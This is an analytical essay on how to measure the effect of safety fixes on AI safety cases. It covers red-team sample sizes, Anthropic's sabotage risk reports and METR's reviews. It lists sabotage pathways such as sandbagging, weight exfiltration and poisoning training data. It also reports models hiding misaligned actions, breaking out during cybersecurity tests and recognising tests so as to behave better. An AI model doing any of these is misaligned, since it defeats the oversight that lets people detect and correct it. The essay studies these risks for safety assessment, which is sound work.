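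It also helps to record which route each team used. If all six early successes came through A and all five later ones came through B, the teams probably switched, and the developer should look at B next. But a team that gets in through A has no reason to try B, so the first round may make B look harder than it is. Asking every team to find as many routes as it can, even after its first success, would correct this. The developer could then use the overlap between the teams' lists to make a capture–recapture estimate of how many routes remain undiscovered.

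### Why ten teams can't settle it

Five successes out of ten look slightly better than six, but chance could easily produce a gap this small. If the fix did nothing and every team had a 60% chance of success, the second group would have fewer successes than the first 41% of the time. If the fix halved the true success rate from 60% to 30%, the number of successes would fall by no more than one 24% of the time.

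A standard 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 45-point fall in the success rate to a 29-point rise. The test therefore can't tell an excellent fix from a harmful one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need roughly this many teams:

| True success rate before and after the fix | Teams needed in each group |
|---|---|
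| 60% and 10% | 14 |
| 60% and 30% | 42 |
| 60% and 40% | 97 |
| 60% and 50% | 390 |

No company is going to hire 780 human red teams to check one fix, but AI red teams make that many tests possible. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, 780 runs would cost about $130,000. But if one model did every run, the runs would tend to favor the same attacks and miss the same weaknesses. They would give a precise estimate of that model's success rate but a poor estimate for an attacker with a different approach, so a developer should split the runs among several models and add a few human teams.

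Recording more than success or failure can reduce the number of runs needed to measure a fix's effect. Claude Mythos Preview finished one of AISI's earlier simulated network attacks in only three of ten attempts but completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, according to AISI. If a fix cut that average to 12 steps but left the number of successes at three, counting only successes would miss the change. Time and cost can reveal similar differences. These measures help only if being stopped earlier, or spending more time or money, would matter to a real attacker.

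Testing is harder still when a developer makes several changes together. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, after its own incident, AISI tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests before resuming most of them. It was sensible to make all three changes at once, because any one might have been worth little without the others. But a before-and-after test would measure only their combined worth. A developer could find out what each change adds by attacking the full set of safeguards and then, in a sealed-off copy of the system, three versions that each leave out one change. If the version without live monitoring is as hard to attack as the full set, monitoring adds little while the other two changes are working, though it could still matter if one of them fails.

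## How much does one fix strengthen a safety case?

Red-team tests can estimate how far a fix lowers the risk. How much the fix strengthens a safety case also depends on what the developers claim in it.

### No open routes, or a risk below the limit

The strongest claim a safety case can make is that no route to serious failure is open. One known open route makes that claim false. If routes A, B and C are known to be open, the claim stays false until all three are closed, so only the last fix strengthens the case for it. Even then the claim is unproven, because there may be routes that nobody has found. A developer can fall back on the weaker claim that no known route is open, but that claim is easiest to make when the developer has hardly looked for routes.

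The other claim is that total risk is below some limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the three routes together create a 16.2% risk. Closing A lowers the risk to 6.9%, which is still too high for the case to succeed. It succeeds once B is closed as well, because the risk falls to 2%. Closing A didn't change the verdict by itself, but it removed 83% of the excess over the limit. Without that fix, closing B would have left the risk at 11.8%.

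Whether a fix is enough also depends on how the attacker behaves. With a limit of 6%, closing A is enough against an attacker that gets one attempt, because the risk is then 5%, but not if the risks add up. A developer's argument is therefore incomplete if it reports a total risk without saying which model of the attacker produced it.

A limit can distort priorities if the developer cares only about the verdict. A trivial fix seems all-important when the risk is 5.1%, but no further fix seems worthwhile at 2%, even if closing C would take almost no effort. British safety law deals with this by requiring employers to keep reducing risks so far as is reasonably practicable.

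AI developers rarely state a numerical limit for the risk that a model will act against them. Anthropic uses ratings such as "very low" and "low", and the commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that these words have no strict definition. A fix could halve the risk without changing the rating, which could also change without any fix if Anthropic's judgement shifted slightly. Elsewhere in its August 2026 report, Anthropic retrospectively changed one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low".

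The credit a fix deserves also depends on which risk is being assessed. Anthropic assesses both the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose, and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If criminals can get the same dangerous help from a rival's model, a fix to Anthropic's model reduces the first risk only a little. The fix can still get full credit under the second assessment, which assumes every developer makes the same fix.

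### Eight pathways in February

Anthropic's February 2026 report covers sabotage that could greatly increase the chance of a global catastrophe, for example by half. If that chance were otherwise 2%, such sabotage would make it 3%. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a model could do this:

1. doing safety research badly on purpose across many tasks, which researchers call sandbagging
2. sabotaging particular pieces of safety research
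3. leaving hidden weaknesses in code for a future misaligned model to use
4. poisoning the training data of future models
5. copying its own weights out of the company and running independently
6. running inside the company for a long time without permission
7. sabotaging research at other large AI developers
8. sabotaging decisions in major governments

Four general claims come before the pathways. Models trained in the usual way are unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently. Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of pre-release tests and investigations, found no such goals. The model could not have undermined that assessment. The model also has limited ability to reason out of sight or to complete long technical projects.

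According to a review by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, Anthropic then goes through the pathways one at a time, names the factors that make each less likely, and estimates how strong each factor is. The overall rating was "very low but not negligible".

Closing one pathway would improve one of the eight detailed arguments. Strengthening a general claim improves all eight, and weakening one damages all eight.

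### Three parts of the total in August

By August, Anthropic had rebuilt the argument around a definition of risk as the expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic divides this into three parts:

**total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk**

Covered risk comes from unintended misalignment that does harm through one of the eight pathways. Uncovered risk comes from unintended misalignment that does harm through some other pathway. Engineered risk comes from a person or an AI system deliberately making a model misaligned.

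Expected harms can be added even when the events are not independent. Closing a pathway therefore reduces the total by the harm expected from that pathway, unless some of that harm moves elsewhere. But it reduces only the covered part of the risk. Suppose covered risk is 1 unit, spread evenly over the eight pathways, and the other two parts are 0.5 units each. Closing one pathway lowers the total from 2 units to 1.875, or by about 6%, and closing all eight lowers it to 1.

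Anthropic's ratings have a similar floor. It claims that engineered risk is "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz notes that this alone keeps the overall rating from being better than "low". On that reading, work on the eight pathways could not return the overall rating to "very low" unless Anthropic also made a stronger argument about deliberate tampering.

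On the risk from dangers outside its list of eight, Anthropic argues that the list is good enough. Mowshowitz rejects this. Anthropic chose the eight dangers and then prepared for them, so its readiness for those eight is weak evidence that it is ready for a ninth. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had prepared without knowing which dangers it would be assessed on. Mowshowitz contrasts the deliberate sabotage on the list with the failures at OpenAI that led to the hack of Hugging Face. Much of the harm in that case was incidental, and it included damage to OpenAI's own training process.

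The scope of the argument also changed. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of harm. According to Mowshowitz, the August argument leaves out such mistakes. Narrowing the scope lowers the stated risk without making anything safer, so the two ratings don't measure the same thing.

### Many claims that rest on one premise

Anthropic splits the covered part again, by whether the misalignment is known and whether it appears in many situations or only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is the chance that it occurs, times the harm expected if it does, times the share of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. The August argument fills in the terms roughly like this:

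| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and widespread | Very low | No separate estimate | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Low when combined with the harm | Combined with the chance | Low |

Most of these reasons for confidence depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A covert capability is an ability to undermine oversight on purpose, for instance by planning something harmful without showing any sign of it. If models lack such abilities, finding no signs of severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any, and safeguards that look for such signs should usually work. Both inferences fail if models do have them. Mowshowitz reports that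 Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would then fail too.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the premise is false. If it's true, ignore the risk. If it's false, each of the eight pathways independently leads to serious failure 10% of the time. At least one of them then does so 57% of the time, and the total risk is 5% of that:

| Change | Total risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85% | |
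| Close one pathway | 2.61% | 8% |
| Close two pathways | 2.34% | 18% |
| Reduce the chance that the premise is false from 5% to 4% | 2.28% | 20% |

Making the premise one percentage point more likely to be true is worth more than closing two whole pathways.

Developers can do this in two ways. One is to make the premise true more often, by avoiding training that might teach a model to conceal things. According to Mowshowitz, the August report discloses that Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to pressure from graders. Researchers worry about this because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out the parts that look bad. Ending this exposure would protect the premise behind all eight pathways, though it wouldn't close any of them.

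The other way is to test the premise. Suppose a test exposes covert capabilities 60% of the time when they exist and never raises a false alarm. The model then has a 3% chance of failing, in which case the developers hold it back. If it passes, the chance that the premise is false drops from 5% to about 2.1%, and the total risk drops from 2.85% to about 1.2%. The test reduces risk only because the developers hold back models that fail. If they would use the model whatever the result, they would learn more about the risk without reducing it.

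The shared premise also makes it unsafe to estimate each term separately and multiply. Suppose the premise has a 5% chance of being false. If it holds, unknown widespread misalignment occurs 0.1% of the time and the safeguards miss 10% of the harm. If it fails, misalignment occurs 10% of the time and the safeguards miss 80%. On average, misalignment occurs 0.6% of the time and the safeguards miss 13.5%, which multiply to 0.08%. The true figure is 0.41%, about five times as high, because the safeguards do worst in the same cases where misalignment is most likely. Multiplying the miss rates of safeguards that share a weakness underestimates the risk for the same reason.

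Anthropic's formula avoids this mistake if the last term is the share of harm missed *given* that the misalignment exists. In the example, that share is 69%. Mowshowitz makes the same objection to Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown widespread misalignment. Misalignment that is still unknown has already got past the assessment, so the safeguards probably won't catch it either. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying only "somewhat", but perhaps not enough.

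### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Covert capabilities are a way for the argument to fail that Anthropic has identified. It may also contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include them:

**total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is unsound × risk if it is unsound)**

They were mainly concerned with very small probabilities, such as the chance that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth. Suppose physicists argue that the chance is one in a billion, but their argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster if it does is one in a thousand. The total chance of disaster is then about one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

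A flaw in a safety case may be in the underlying theory, the model built from it or the calculation. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add little to the explosion, an error they would not have found by checking their arithmetic again.

For an AI system, suppose the safety case puts the risk at 1% and is 95% likely to be sound. If it is unsound, the risk is 20%. Then:

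| Change | Total risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95% | |
| Halve the modelled risk to 0.5% | 1.48% | 24% |
| Raise the chance that the argument is sound to 99% | 1.19% | 39% |
| Close every route in the model | 1.00% | 49% |

Raising the chance of soundness by one percentage point lowers the total risk here as much as removing a fifth of the modelled risk. If the limit were 1%, the developers could close every route to failure they know about and still not get below it. They could get below it by halving the modelled risk and raising the chance of soundness above about 97.4%.

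Nobody can measure the 95% or the 20% directly. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so assuming disaster whenever an argument fails would be too pessimistic. But leaving out the second term means assuming that the argument is certainly sound, which is much less plausible than 95%. The term also limits how much any fix can lower the estimated risk. A developer that says closing a route has cut the risk from one in a million to one in two million is almost certainly wrong about the total, because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument is far larger than either figure.

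### Why the rating rose

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report rated the risk as very low but not fully negligible, and its February report gave much the same rating. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. It had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases, had seen earlier versions actively hide what they had done. It still thought seriously harmful actions were not much more likely.

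Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. These included three of the four break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. In the formula, this means a lower chance that the arguments are sound. If that chance falls from 95% to 90%, the total rises from 1.95% to 2.9%, an increase of about half, even though no route has become easier.

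The incidents gave Anthropic a reason to be less certain because they raised doubts about whether it would notice misbehaviour. It found the three cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts after the fact. Mowshowitz adds that events at OpenAI prompted the search, and asks how Anthropic can be so sure that it would notice. That is a fair challenge to the August argument that a model trying to do harm would probably have to try many times and get caught at least once. It isn't conclusive, because the incidents happened in tests, and that part of the argument is about models doing ordinary work inside the company.

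In September, after publishing the new rating, Anthropic was still only planning its assessment of the UK AI Security Institute's incident with Claude Mythos 5. It was right to raise the rating before knowing what the transcripts contained, because a developer that waits for a full explanation of every incident keeps its old rating when it has the least reason to trust that rating.

Correcting the internet setting closed the route behind the three incidents, but it does little to restore the rating. To restore it, Anthropic would have to find out why nobody noticed the problem at the time and show that it would now detect a similar one.

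Mowshowitz found several of the arguments weak and would have been inclined to rate the risk "medium", but also praised Anthropic for disclosing mistakes it could have kept to itself. If companies lose credit for every mistake they admit, a safety case that discloses little will look stronger than an honest one.

### What METR doubted

METR has reviewed the argument at each stage. Its conclusions have always been close to Anthropic's, but it has had more doubts about the reasons for them.

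METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without this being obvious in Anthropic's tests. METR thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and became only slightly less confident that the risk was low.

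In its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main doubt was whether the alignment assessment was sensitive enough. The model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour that was found elsewhere, and it might have missed more of the same kind.

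These doubts are about whether anyone would notice misalignment if it were there, so they affect every pathway. Consistent with this, METR asked for deeper study of whether models recognise tests and whether they disguise misaligned reasoning. An extra safeguard on pathway 5 would not have addressed either concern.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed the August argument for METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto it, but removed nothing. Their agreement that the risk is low is useful evidence that this conclusion follows from what Anthropic wrote down,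 but much weaker evidence that the report covers everything important.

METR had far more access for its November review of a different section, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for this danger if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic treats crossing it as an early warning, not as a sign that the danger has arrived. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold.

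Closing a route to failure doesn't help keep a model below a threshold like this one, because it doesn't make the model less capable of research. It can only help show that the model is acceptable to use after it crosses the threshold. The developer can also change the threshold, and Anthropic reworded this one in the August report. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording is acceptable, but he expects companies to revise or ignore any threshold that a model crosses in a way that seems harmless, and he would prefer that they keep their promises. Replacing a bad threshold can be reasonable, but doing so just as a model reaches it makes the safety case look stronger without reducing the risk.

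### Arguments with more than one leg

Engineers sometimes support a safety claim with two separate arguments, or "legs", so that the claim still has support if one is wrong. One leg might be a mathematical check of a program and the other a long series of tests.

Suppose the first argument is 95% likely to be sound. Adding a second argument that is only 80% likely to be sound, and fails independently of the first, leaves a 1% chance that both are wrong. In the example with a modelled risk of 1%, this cuts the total risk from 1.95% to 1.19%, the same reduction as making the first argument 99% likely to be sound. Even a fairly weak second argument can therefore reduce the total risk more than halving the modelled risk would.

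That advantage shrinks if the legs share a premise. Suppose three of the five percentage points of doubt about the first leg come from a premise that the second leg also needs. The chance that both legs fail is then about 3.4%, and the total falls only to 1.65%. Bowman and colleagues originally planned a case with three legs for the pilot report, with separate arguments about capability, intentions and control. The August argument still includes reasons of all three kinds, but they depend on the claim about covert capabilities.

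Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, worked through an idealised safety argument with two legs, one based on testing and one on verification. In one plausible version, adding the second leg cut the doubt about the claim to a third. In others, adding it reduced confidence in the claim, even though all its evidence was favourable. They took no position on whether this happens with real experts and systems.

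The second result is possible because favourable evidence can cast doubt on how it was collected. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI model recognises a set of tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. If it doesn't recognise them, it has only a 5% chance of a perfect result, since most models fail at least one test. After a perfect result, the chance that the model recognised the tests rises from 10% to 69%. If the other leg also relies on the model not recognising tests, the perfect result weakens both legs.

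A test that finds a few minor problems can therefore support a safety case better than one that finds none. But if developers then train the model until those tests find no problems, the tests lose much of their value as evidence. Mowshowitz worries that this can happen in subtle ways even if nobody trains on the tests directly, because developers know what they are going to measure. Claude raised the same concern when Anthropic had it review the August argument.

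A safety case can also lower a reader's confidence if its arguments are weaker than the reader expected. Mowshowitz assumed that Anthropic had presented its best case, found it weaker than expected, and became modestly less confident that the risk was low. Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise AI developers for building the model first and writing the argument afterwards. This order helps explain weak arguments, because developers then have to use whatever evidence they have, and several legs may depend on the same tests. Developers who planned the argument first could choose evidence that fails for different reasons, such as one leg based on the model's behaviour and another based on permissions it never receives.

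METR's review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on a leg of this kind. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. That experience doesn't depend on the alignment assessment, but it is weak evidence about a model that waits for a better opportunity, or about sabotage whose effects take years to appear. A model that stays inside the company also has no record of public use. Anthropic's most capable model in August was one it called Model 2, and Axios reported that the company did not plan to release it. A safety case for such a model needs a different second leg, such as testing by outside evaluators who have full access and use tests the developer has never seen.
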